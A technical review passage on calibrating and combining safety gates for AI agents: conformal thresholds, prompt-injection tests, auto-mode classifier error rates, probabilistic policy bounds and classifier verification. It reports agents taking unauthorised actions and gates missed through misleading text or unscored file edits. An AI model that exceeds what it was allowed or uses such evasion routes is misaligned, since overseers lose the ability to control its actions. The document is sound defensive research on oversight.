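If k rounds down to zero, no score can serve as the threshold and the gate must block everything, which satisfies the theorem but makes the assistant useless. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/a − 1. A 5% target needs 19 labelled violations, a 1% target needs 99, and a 0.1% target needs 999.

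Longer episodes require more labelled violations. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% over 50 actions, the union bound allows a 0.1% chance of a miss per action, so the company needs about 1,000 labelled violations. Even then, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single violation that the judge scores as harmless could make the gate block almost everything.

Ray calibrates on whole episodes instead of dividing the target among the steps. Each episode gets one number, the lowest score among its violating actions. The gate lets a violation through in that episode exactly when this number is below the threshold. The same ranking argument then applies to episodes, so a 5% target needs only 19 of them, regardless of their length. But someone must label every step, and the calibration episodes must be exchangeable with future ones.

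Calibrating only on episodes that contain a violation gives a bound that does not depend on how common attacks are. An episode with no violations cannot contain a miss, so 19 harmless episodes would satisfy the formula even if the gate never blocked anything. That guarantee would be valid if future episodes were just as harmless, but it would offer no protection once attacks began.

*CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate mobile apps, bounds the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. This measure has the same weakness, because if 1 proposal in 200 is harmful, a gate that allows everything meets a 1% target.

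Averaging can also hide failures in one part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers the separate fields of a tool call. Text from an untrusted email may reasonably affect the body of a reply, but it should never determine who gets paid. Fields that name a recipient or account made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data. A 1% limit on violations averaged over all fields therefore allows a rate of up to about 8% in those fields, if all the violations occur there. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall rate was only 2.9%, yet the gate allowed every attacked recipient or account field.

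The method sets a separate threshold for each type of field, so each type must meet the data requirement on its own. Recipient and account fields had between 145 and 531 examples per model, enough for a 1% target, but passwords and other credentials had at most 22. The lowest target that could have been certified for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so the method pools such rare fields with other high-risk ones.

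### Twenty-three judges and 35 violations

Ray's main offline test had the same shortage. It used 132 items from AgentDojo, made up of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. The items contained only instructions, not the tool calls or conversation that a deployed gate would receive. Twenty-three judges scored every item. Across judges, the chance that a random violation outscored a random compliant item ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not consistently better.

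Ray then split the items in half 500 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to measure the results. With a 5% target for a single action, the threshold for all 23 judges blocked everything.

The number of violations fully explains this result. Half of 35 is 17 or 18, so k is 5% of 18 or 19, which rounds down to zero. A perfect judge would have received the same threshold, so the result is evidence about how much data calibration needs, not about the quality of the judges. Using all 35 violations would have given a k of 1 but left none for the test.

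At a 10% target, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest violation score in the sample. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the gate missed 1.0% of violations and falsely blocked 78.0% of compliant items, with a 95% interval from 66.0% to 90.1%. The small sample also contributed to this high false-block rate, because with 99 violations the threshold could have been set above the nine lowest violation scores. At a 20% target, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but its upper limit was 26.4%, so the data do not confirm that the gate met the target.

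False blocks can be much rarer when the judge separates the two classes well. Ray also tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges on 60 labelled tool calls, with a 10% target.

| Judge | Chance that a violation outscores a compliant action | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | 6.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 6.4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.8% | 3.8% | 4% |

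These figures come from a small, hand-picked set, and at a 5% target all four judges again blocked everything.

### Limiting false blocks instead

Examples of legitimate email are far easier to collect than examples of attacks. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use them to limit the opposite error. Their filter gives each new email the number

p = (1 + number of legitimate calibration emails with a score at least as high) / (n + 1).

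With 2,000 calibration emails and a 1% target, the filter flags an email if at most 19 of them look at least as suspicious. By the same ranking argument, it flags at most 1% of legitimate emails on average.

Bista and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of choosing a threshold that meets the target on a validation set. They tested three judges on public email collections. One was BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and the other two were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025.

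| Judge | False blocks, usual threshold | False blocks, ConformalGuard | Misses, usual threshold | Misses, ConformalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 43.6% |

The large increase in misses for GPT-4o comes from its coarse scores. The model gave only 10 different scores, and Claude gave 11, so the threshold could move only in big steps. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomised GPT-4o runs, the number of different scores rose to 105. The filter then missed 26.8% of attacks, with a false-block rate of 0.5%.

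A filter that never flagged anything would meet the false-block target, so meeting it doesn't limit how many attacks are missed. The measured miss rates may not hold in a real inbox, because about 71% of the "attacks" were ordinary spam and the emails came from collections so different that a simple program could identify the source 97.7% of the time. For the payments assistant, a limit on false blocks reduces the number of false alarms that staff have to review. With BERT as the judge and a phishing rate of 2%, it would spare them 25 false alarms per 10,000 emails.

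There may be no gate on the frontier that keeps both error rates as low as a company wants. In the three-score example, any gate that misses at most 10% of violations falsely blocks at least 20% of compliant emails. More calibration data would not help, because the judge gives some violations and some compliant emails the same score.

### Targets that no threshold can meet

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives another limit, for systems that withhold an output when they have too little confidence in it. Let μ be the average error if the system withholds nothing, α the highest acceptable average error among released outputs, and M the largest possible error of one output. If the system releases a share p of its outputs, the released ones contribute at most αp to the average and the withheld ones at most M(1 − p). So

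μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), which means that the withheld share is at least (μ − α) / (M − α).

In one test, a 72-billion-parameter model had a 24% error rate when extracting names from text. To reduce the error rate among the remaining outputs to 10%, any method must withhold at least 15.6% of all outputs, even if it identifies every error perfectly. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate, the minimum is 35.6%. The same arithmetic applies to a gate. If 30% of a hijacked agent's proposals break the policy and the owner wants at most 1% of executed actions to be violations, the gate must block at least 29.3% of proposals.

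Actual methods fall well short of this ideal. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. At strict targets, the most successful of three statistical methods certified only 80 of them.

The certificates also failed when the data changed. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error was above the target. The released outputs exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each result did not fix this at any of seven adjustment speeds. A monitor that received the correct answer for every output correctly certified none of the 16, but a gate in real use rarely gets the correct answer for every action.

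### A block changes what the agent does next

A gate also changes the data it receives, because after a block the assistant may give up, ask the user or try to send the same information another way. Logs recorded without a gate contain none of these reactions.

Ray proves that such logs are not enough to predict how a gate will perform. For example, two agents, A and B, could each propose two actions, the first of which breaks the policy 20% of the time. If the gate allows it, both agents follow it with a compliant action. If the gate blocks it, A still proposes a compliant action, but B proposes a violation half the time. The judge gives every action the same score, so the gate can prevent all violations only by always blocking the first action, which causes 0.8 false blocks per episode. That is enough for A, but for B the gate must also block the second action, which raises the figure to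 1.3. The ungated logs and the judge's scores are identical for A and B, so no analysis of them can show which figure applies.

A gate with a memory of its own decisions can do better than a fixed threshold. In a small example by Ray, an agent retries after a block, and the first score helps predict whether the retry is a violation. With a 5% limit on risk, the best gate with full memory falsely blocks 0.55 actions per episode on average, compared with 1.14 for a gate limited to fixed thresholds. But finding the best gate requires a model of how the agent reacts, which an offline test doesn't provide.

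To observe such reactions, Ray ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through 949 AgentDojo episodes that each contained a prompt injection, first without a gate and then with each of two gates.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

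The gate with the 3B judge clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried. Much of that blocking was in the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The gate blocked 85% of calls there and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction in attacks with the 7B judge could be due to chance. Both gates used fixed thresholds that Ray had not calibrated, so the runs do not test the conformal guarantee.

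Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the offline test, did little to stop attacks in the live runs. In the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes, a difference that could be due to chance. Task success fell from 41% to 33%.

Ray repeated 389 of the episodes and compared each with its ungated counterpart. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes steers an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Part of this may be noise, because the number of successful attacks without any gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs.

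This feedback could break the exchangeability assumption, since the violations an agent attempts after a block may differ from those in the calibration set. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights calibration data to correct for changes caused by an agent's own policy. According to *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), that method gives only an average guarantee, which may not hold for a particular calibration set. Baheri and Wei's shield avoids the feedback problem because its limit covers whatever the agent proposes next, but it needs predicates that are always right.

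### Text written to mislead the judge

An attacker can also keep the action the same and change the text given to the judge about it. An email that leaks private data is just as harmful if the surrounding text makes it look routine. Calibration on ordinary violations does not account for such manipulation.

Ray adds a margin to the bound. Suppose an attacker may change the judge's input by a limited amount, such as a fixed number of words, without changing the action. Let η be the most that any such change could raise the miss rate, at any threshold. If δ is the original limit for an episode of H actions, then

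P(violation gets through) ≤ δ + H × η, up to a maximum of 1.

With a 5% limit and 50 actions, a margin η of one percentage point per action raises the bound to 55%. Engineers can restore the original limit by calibrating each action to δ/H − η, but only if η is less than δ/H, which is 0.1% here. A margin of 0.05% would halve the target for each action and double the number of labelled violations needed to about 2,000.

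Measured margins are far larger. Ray added the same short piece of misleading text to each of the 35 AgentDojo violations, with the blocking threshold at 50 out of 100. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. Results for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. A margin of 20 points makes the bound useless for any episode of five or more actions.

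The opposite result would not have been enough for a certificate. A test, however many texts it uses, shows only that η is at least as large as the biggest increase observed. The formula needs an upper bound over every change the attacker could make, and Ray provides none for these judges. Rules that code can check, such as the daily payment limit, are unaffected because they don't use the judge.

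Anthropic tries to reduce the margin by restricting its classifier's input. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not tool results, where injected text usually arrives, or the agent's explanations of its actions. It therefore cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one the agent made up. A hijacked agent can still influence the classifier through its commands.

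### Error rates of a deployed judge

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used example of such a gate. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and a second stage rechecks anything the first flags. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real unauthorised ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

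The measured rates depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results for a later version, including results from attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not.

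| Test | Actions tested | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | Not applicable |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |
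| Ji and colleagues, actions that the classifier reviewed | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the workloads were so different. A miss rate depends on both the judge and the population of violations, which is why the conformal guarantee needs exchangeability.

The 52 real cases are probably closest to what an ordinary user faces, but they are few. If 17% means 9 misses, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic does not offer a conformal certificate, and 52 violations are too few to support a useful one for long tasks. The lowest failure rate it could target for a single action is 1 in 53, or 1.9%, which gives a union bound of 94% over 50 actions.

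In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If only the 72 scenarios are treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 4.1%. Without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

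Human review is a weak alternative for routine commands. In the study with paid testers, each person saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Of 1,053 people, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

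Some of the misses that Ji and colleagues found occurred because the judge never scored the action, so neither a more accurate judge nor a different threshold would have prevented them. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, and these edits made up 36.8% of the 253 state-changing actions in their test. The miss rate was 81.0% when these edits were included. Agents often edited a file to get the same effect when the expected command was unavailable.

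## Combining several uncertain checks into one risk bound

A calibrated threshold turns one judge's score into a decision, but some decisions depend on several uncertain facts. The decision to let the assistant send a report to a supplier, for example, may depend on whether either of two source files contained private data and whether a redaction tool removed it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper limit on the probability that such an action breaks the policy. The limit holds however the checks' errors are related, as long as the error rates used are correct.

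### FORGE and its true-or-false facts

Their method extends FORGE, a gate from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) that enforces policies written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, and links each event to the later events that may depend on it. One policy blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. Recursive rules track these two dependencies by passing labels along the links. As in *Tether*, the number of steps doesn't matter, and a single denial blocks an action.

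Before an action takes effect, FORGE derives everything that follows from the recorded facts and the rules. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. Extra links in the graph can only cause false blocks, but a missing link can let through an action that should be blocked.

On AgentDojo, with prompts that repeated the user's request, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. When there was no attack, task completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, and to 33.2% under a stricter information-flow policy. In customer-service tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

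### Two messages that each pass

FORGE needs each fact to be true or false, so a detector's probability must first go through a threshold, which discards the detector's uncertainty. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a user sends an agent unreleased revenue figures under a project codename, then asks it to draft a press release from them. The policy forbids a call to an outside service if the call depends on any message about a particular company. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being about that company and the second 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, neither message counts as being about the company, so the gate allows the call.

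But the call breaks the policy if *either* message is about the company. The probability of that is 0.45 + 0.25 − q, where q is the probability that both are.

| How the two facts are related | Both true (q) | At least one true |
|---|---|---|
| Never true together | 0 | 0.70 |
| Independent | 0.1125 | 0.5875 |
| The second is true only when the first is | 0.25 | 0.45 |

When the relationship between the facts is unknown, the gate can only bound the risk between 0.45 and 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compare the upper end with a single threshold for the whole action, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the call. If the facts overlap completely, the risk is actually 0.45 and the block was unnecessary.

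### From error rates to a worst case

Each uncertain starting fact gets an interval of possible probabilities. For a redaction tool, engineers count failures on labelled examples and use the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure rate. For a file, the interval comes from a calibrated classifier. The final risk bound is guaranteed only if every interval contains the true probability. By the union bound, three 95% confidence intervals together guarantee only 85% confidence in the result.

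Rules then describe what each tool does to the data. In another of their examples, an agent redacts file A, adds the contents of file B, copies the result and sends it to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1.

| Step | The result is sensitive if | Worst case | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact A | A was sensitive and redaction failed | 0.10 | 0.09 |
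| Add B | the redacted text or B was sensitive | 0.30 | 0.272 |
| Copy | the original was sensitive | 0.30 | 0.272 |

For "and", the worst case is the smaller of the two probabilities, which occurs when redaction fails only on sensitive files. For "or", it is their sum. A company that blocks emails at 30% risk would stop this one if it used the worst case, but send it if it assumed independence. Assuming independence can cause much larger errors, as with the two reviewers earlier. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, the chance that both runs fail may still be 10%, rather than the 1% calculated by assuming independence.

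Working through the steps one at a time is enough here. In a larger graph, one file may affect the result by several routes, and the worst cases for different steps may contradict each other. The exact method therefore treats the probability of every combination of true and false facts as an unknown. These probabilities must add up to 1 and agree with the starting intervals, and any combination that breaks a rule has probability zero. The bound is the largest total probability that the unsafe combinations can have. Finding it means solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but the program's size doubles with every added fact. Six facts give 64 combinations, and 40 give about a trillion.

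### A faster bound that errs on the safe side

To get an answer in time, Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which is 820 numbers for 40 facts. They first split long rules so that each has at most two inputs, which makes pairs enough to express every rule. For example, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The numbers go into a table called a moment matrix. If they come from real probabilities, the matrix is positive semidefinite, because the average of the square of any weighted sum of the facts cannot be negative. A solver finds the highest risk among all matrices that have this property and satisfy the rules. This problem is a semidefinite program whose size grows only polynomially with the number of facts.

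The relaxed bound cannot be lower than the exact worst case, because every probability distribution that fits the intervals and the rules produces a matrix that meets the solver's conditions. Some matrices that no distribution could produce also meet these conditions, and one of them may have a higher risk. A gate that uses the relaxed bound can therefore block an action that the exact bound would allow, but it never allows an action that the exact bound would block.

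The two-message example shows that the published constraints can overstate the risk, because they allow the probability of a pair to be negative. Solving them by hand gives a probability of about −0.10 that both facts are true, and hence a risk of 0.80 instead of 0.70. Requiring probabilities to be nonnegative would remove this error. The proof also assumes an exact solution to the relaxed problem, so an implementation should add a small margin for the solver's numerical error.

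Engineers can lower the bound if they know how some facts are related. For instance, if the two messages are positively correlated, q is at least 0.1125 and the worst case falls to 0.5875.

### Tests against the exact calculation

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 command sequences from Intercode-NL2Bash, a benchmark of terminal tasks, and 377 tool-calling runs from ATBench. They compared it with three alternatives. Praline, the system from *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025), also allows for correlation, but it searches for a nearly exact bound and can run out of time. A Monte Carlo method averaged 10,000 random simulations that treated the facts as independent. The third applied a threshold to each fact, as FORGE would, and its results are for the best of nine thresholds.

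The table gives the range of results for overall risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. "Caught" (the paper's "security") is the share of violations that the method blocked. "Correct blocks" (the paper's "utility") is the share of the method's blocks that were violations.

| Method | Intercode: caught | Intercode: correct blocks | ATBench: caught | ATBench: correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.3–100% |
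| Praline | 100% | 97.1–97.9% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Monte Carlo | 60.0–70.2% | 100% | 78.7–91.9% | 100% |
| Threshold on each fact | 70.2–93.9% | 96.9–100% | 83.5–96.5% | 94.9–100% |

The semidefinite bound took 0.22 seconds on average for Intercode and 0.30 seconds for ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. It was slower than Praline on six larger problems about secrets leaking through a computer's registers, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 0.33. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter for an office assistant.

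These results provide little evidence about real leaks. The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random and counted an action as a "violation" if its risk, as calculated by the exact linear program, exceeded the limit. The table therefore measures how closely each method matches the exact worst case, which Monte Carlo is not designed to calculate. The researchers also left out terminal and tool-calling tasks with more than 12 starting facts and rules because the exact calculation was infeasible, although an approximation would be most useful for those tasks.

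The worst-case risk, like the union bound, can reach 100% over a long episode, for example when a report draws on 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive. The gate must then block the report or ask a person to approve it, and people who get frequent requests may start approving them without reading.

Measuring how often failures coincide can make the bound tighter. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a similar linear program to find the lowest possible reliability of a chain of agents. If four stages each work 75% of the time and nothing is known about how their failures depend on each other, the guaranteed reliability is zero. On recorded data from a four-stage system, using 14 measured quantities instead of 10 raised the guarantee from 24.6% to 41.2%. They also prove that if a standard model of dependence is wrong, fitting it to more data can narrow the confidence interval around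 the wrong answer.

The method also needs a rule for every tool. Such a rule is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but an agent may write a new script for each task. *Tether* avoids part of this problem by tracing what a script does when it runs.

### When an attacker can change the error rates

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates, but cannot change those rates. They suggest that the second assumption could hold if the detectors read only text from trusted sources, or if they are robust to any change an attacker could make. They do not test either condition.

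Neither fits the email assistant well. A hijacked assistant could translate a contract or spell out its account numbers before passing it to the redaction tool. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which language models missed 12% of out-of-scope requests, and 71% after adversarial rewording. If an attack raised the redaction tool's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.7, the worst case in the file example would rise from 0.3 to 0.9, but the gate would still calculate 0.3.

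An attacker may not need to alter the text, because a hijacked agent could pick a file on which redaction always fails. The linear program does not cover this case. It allows any correlation between facts but assumes each probability stays within its interval.

Engineers could set the upper limit to 1 for every detector that an attacker might influence. The bound would then be valid, but it would also be 1 in the file example, so the gate would block the email.

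### Layers whose success rates multiply

Bensalem and colleagues instead combine checks in three separately certified layers. They argue that an agent needs all three because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a care robot brings water to residents. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules. The operational layer checks that the robot is certified for the conditions in the building. The functional layer prevents collisions and excessive force during the visit.

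The robot is safe only if all three layers succeed:

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational | user) × P(functional | user and operational).

The vertical bar means "given that", so each later rate counts only cases in which the earlier layers succeeded. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) proves the general rule that guaranteed success rates can be multiplied if each is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. If they are ordinary averages over all cases, only the sum of the failure rates gives a safe limit on the overall failure rate.

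Bensalem and colleagues give an example with three layers whose hypothetical success rates are 95%, 90% and 92%. The failure rates add up to 23%, so the system is safe at least 77% of the time. If the second and third layers instead succeed in 94% and 96% of the cases that reach them, multiplying those rates by the first layer's 95% gives 85.7%. Multiplying the three original rates gives 78.7%, which is guaranteed only with a further assumption such as independence.

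The illustrative numbers are inconsistent. Bensalem and colleagues also assume that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of cases and that all three fail together in 0.4%. The probability of safety is then exactly 82.6%, not 85.7%, and the conditional rates should be 91.6% and 94.9%.

One of their formulas is also wrong. It adds the three pairwise overlaps to the 77% floor and gives a lower limit of 83.0%, which is above the exact value of 82.6%. The formula treats cases where all three layers fail as if they were safe. Li shows that adding all the pairwise overlaps is invalid for three or more layers, and proposes adding only overlaps that link the layers without forming a loop. Here, that means adding two of the three overlaps, which gives a valid lower limit of 81%.

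In Li's two-stage test, which classified network attacks, measuring the overlap improved the certified bound by only 0.6% on average. Auditing the whole chain directly improved it by 13.7%, but that requires access to both stages at once. For separately built layers, adding the failure rates may be nearly as good as measuring the overlap.

Li also explains why the effect of shared failures on risk depends on the design. Any single failure makes the robot unsafe, so fewer cases are unsafe when failures coincide. When several checkers examine the same output, harm occurs only if enough of them fail together, which shared failures make more likely.

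### Votes from several checkers

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have several copies of a language model vote on each answer. If fewer than k of n checkers approve, the system generates a new answer and holds another vote. If each checker independently approves a bad answer with probability a, that answer passes with probability

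P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n. Good answers pass more often, so with a well-chosen k, adding checkers makes the share of bad answers among those released fall exponentially.

In one test, an attacker tried to get a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5, an old model, to reveal a password. The bot revealed it in 11 of 50 sampled replies. On average, checkers approved 18.4% of these bad replies and 95.3% of the good ones. From these averages, Watts and Sokol project a failure rate of one in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked reply. Giving each sampled reply its own approval rate yields a more careful estimate of about 160 times.

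The measured results were much more modest. With six checkers, 3.2% of released replies still revealed the password. In another test, where a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to accept a wrong answer to a maths problem, voting cut errors from 62% to 15.6%. Watts and Sokol report requiring four approvals, but their formula gives their predictions of 2.2% and 15.5% only with three approvals. With four, it gives about 0.4% and 3.7%.

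The exponential decline holds only if the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. More votes average out random disagreement between checkers, but they cannot correct a mistake they all make. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 gives away the password in a riddle that every checker approves. Since 78% of replies are safe, at least 0.13% of released replies would be bad however many checkers voted, which is more than a billion times the projected rate. The sample of 50 replies could easily have missed such riddles, since finding none in 50 would still leave a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on their frequency.

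Using different models as checkers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

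where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would raise it above 2.6. Some of the shared errors may reflect doubtful labels, since the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

More accurate judges can also share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from smaller open models were worth about 3.5, but were much less accurate. The formula measures how much independent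 information the votes contain and does not predict how often a majority will be wrong.

Without measuring how often checkers miss the same replies, we can't guarantee that three of them have a lower miss rate than one. For the password, adding a plain text search would probably help more than adding another model, because the search flags every reply that contains the exact word, however persuasive the rest of the reply is. It would still miss the riddle, which doesn't contain the word.

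## Formal verification of a learned harm classifier

A plain text search is easy to reason about, but most harmful text contains no fixed word to search for. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a learned classifier flags every point in a region of harmful content, including untested inputs. The proof failed for all three classifiers they trained. The implications for real prompts are less clear, because the region consists of numbers inside the classifier rather than text.

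### Why text has no natural neighbourhood

Neural network verification developed mainly on images. Changing every pixel of an image by a tiny amount gives one that looks the same, so an engineer can ask for a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every image in this neighbourhood of tiny changes. The neighbourhood contains infinitely many images, but it has a simple shape and a clear meaning.

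Text has no equivalent of a small numerical change, because no word is 1% of the way from "pay" to "refund". Counting changed words doesn't measure the change in meaning either, since adding "not" to an instruction reverses it and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. One solution is to define a prompt's neighbourhood by edits to its text. Erase-and-check, which the OECD's catalogue entry *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* describes, gives a guarantee for harmful prompts to which an attacker has added text, for example at the end. This kind of guarantee does not cover a prompt that the attacker has reworded.

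Another solution is to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and define the neighbourhood as a region around that vector. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that few vectors correspond to any sentence. They drew a tiny cube around each of 3,400 questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human, and a verifier proved a small classifier correct on 88.67% of the cubes. But the cubes contained only 1.95% of 144,500 new variants of the questions. A single box around all the questions contained 50.91% of the variants, but the verifier could not prove the classifier correct on it. With medical questions, the verifier succeeded on 97.86% of the tiny cubes, which contained 10 of 11,209 variants.

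### The lowest score in a box

Kezins and colleagues also draw boxes, but they do so just before the classifier's last step. The main part of the classifier is a language model that turns a text into a vector x of d numbers. The last layer, called the head, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b, and score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

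The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ. Exact verification is too slow for a whole language model, and approximate methods lose precision at every layer until their bounds are useless, but the classifier's head is simple enough to verify exactly.

In a box, each coordinate xᵢ can take any value between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, whatever the other coordinates are. The score always rises with z, so the lowest score occurs where z is lowest. Each term wᵢxᵢ depends on only one coordinate, so we can minimise the terms separately. A term with a positive weight is lowest at lᵢ, and a term with a negative weight is lowest at uᵢ. Therefore

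z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. If not, the corner is a counterexample. A box has 2ᵈ corners, but the formula finds the worst one in a single pass through the coordinates.

Suppose there are two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, and b is zero. The first coordinate runs from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 3. The lowest z is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, at the corner (1, 3), which gives a score of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the box contains a point the classifier treats as harmless. If the second coordinate stopped at 1, the lowest z would be 1, the score would be 0.73, and the box would pass.

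The failure may be at a point that no real text maps to. The box in this example could have come from two harmful texts, one at (1, 0) and one at (2, 3). Their values of z are 2 and 1, so the classifier flags both, along with every point on the line between them. The failure is at the corner (1, 3), which takes its first coordinate from one text and its second from the other.

Kezins and colleagues remove some of this empty space by rotating each box to follow the main directions of the data. They also rotate the weights, so the scores do not change. In the example, the best rotation would shrink the box to the line between the two texts, and the box would pass.

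The tightest region of this kind is the convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around the sample points. Because z is a weighted sum, its lowest value over the hull occurs at one of the sample texts. Verifying the hull would therefore find a failure only when running the classifier on the samples would also find one. If a box fails verification even though the classifier flags every sample inside it, the failure must lie in the part of the box outside the hull.

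### Every box contained a counterexample

The three classifiers were based on BERT, GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) and Llama-3.1-8B (an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters). Kezins and colleagues defined the harmful region using 10,000 records from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. They first drew one box around all the records, then grouped similar records and drew a box around each group.

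They tried two thresholds for each classifier, chosen using 100 harmful and 100 benign test records. One balanced misses against false blocks. The other was the lowest score of any harmful test record, so the classifier caught all 100. The two thresholds were the same for Llama. For all three classifiers and both thresholds, every set of boxes contained a point below the threshold.

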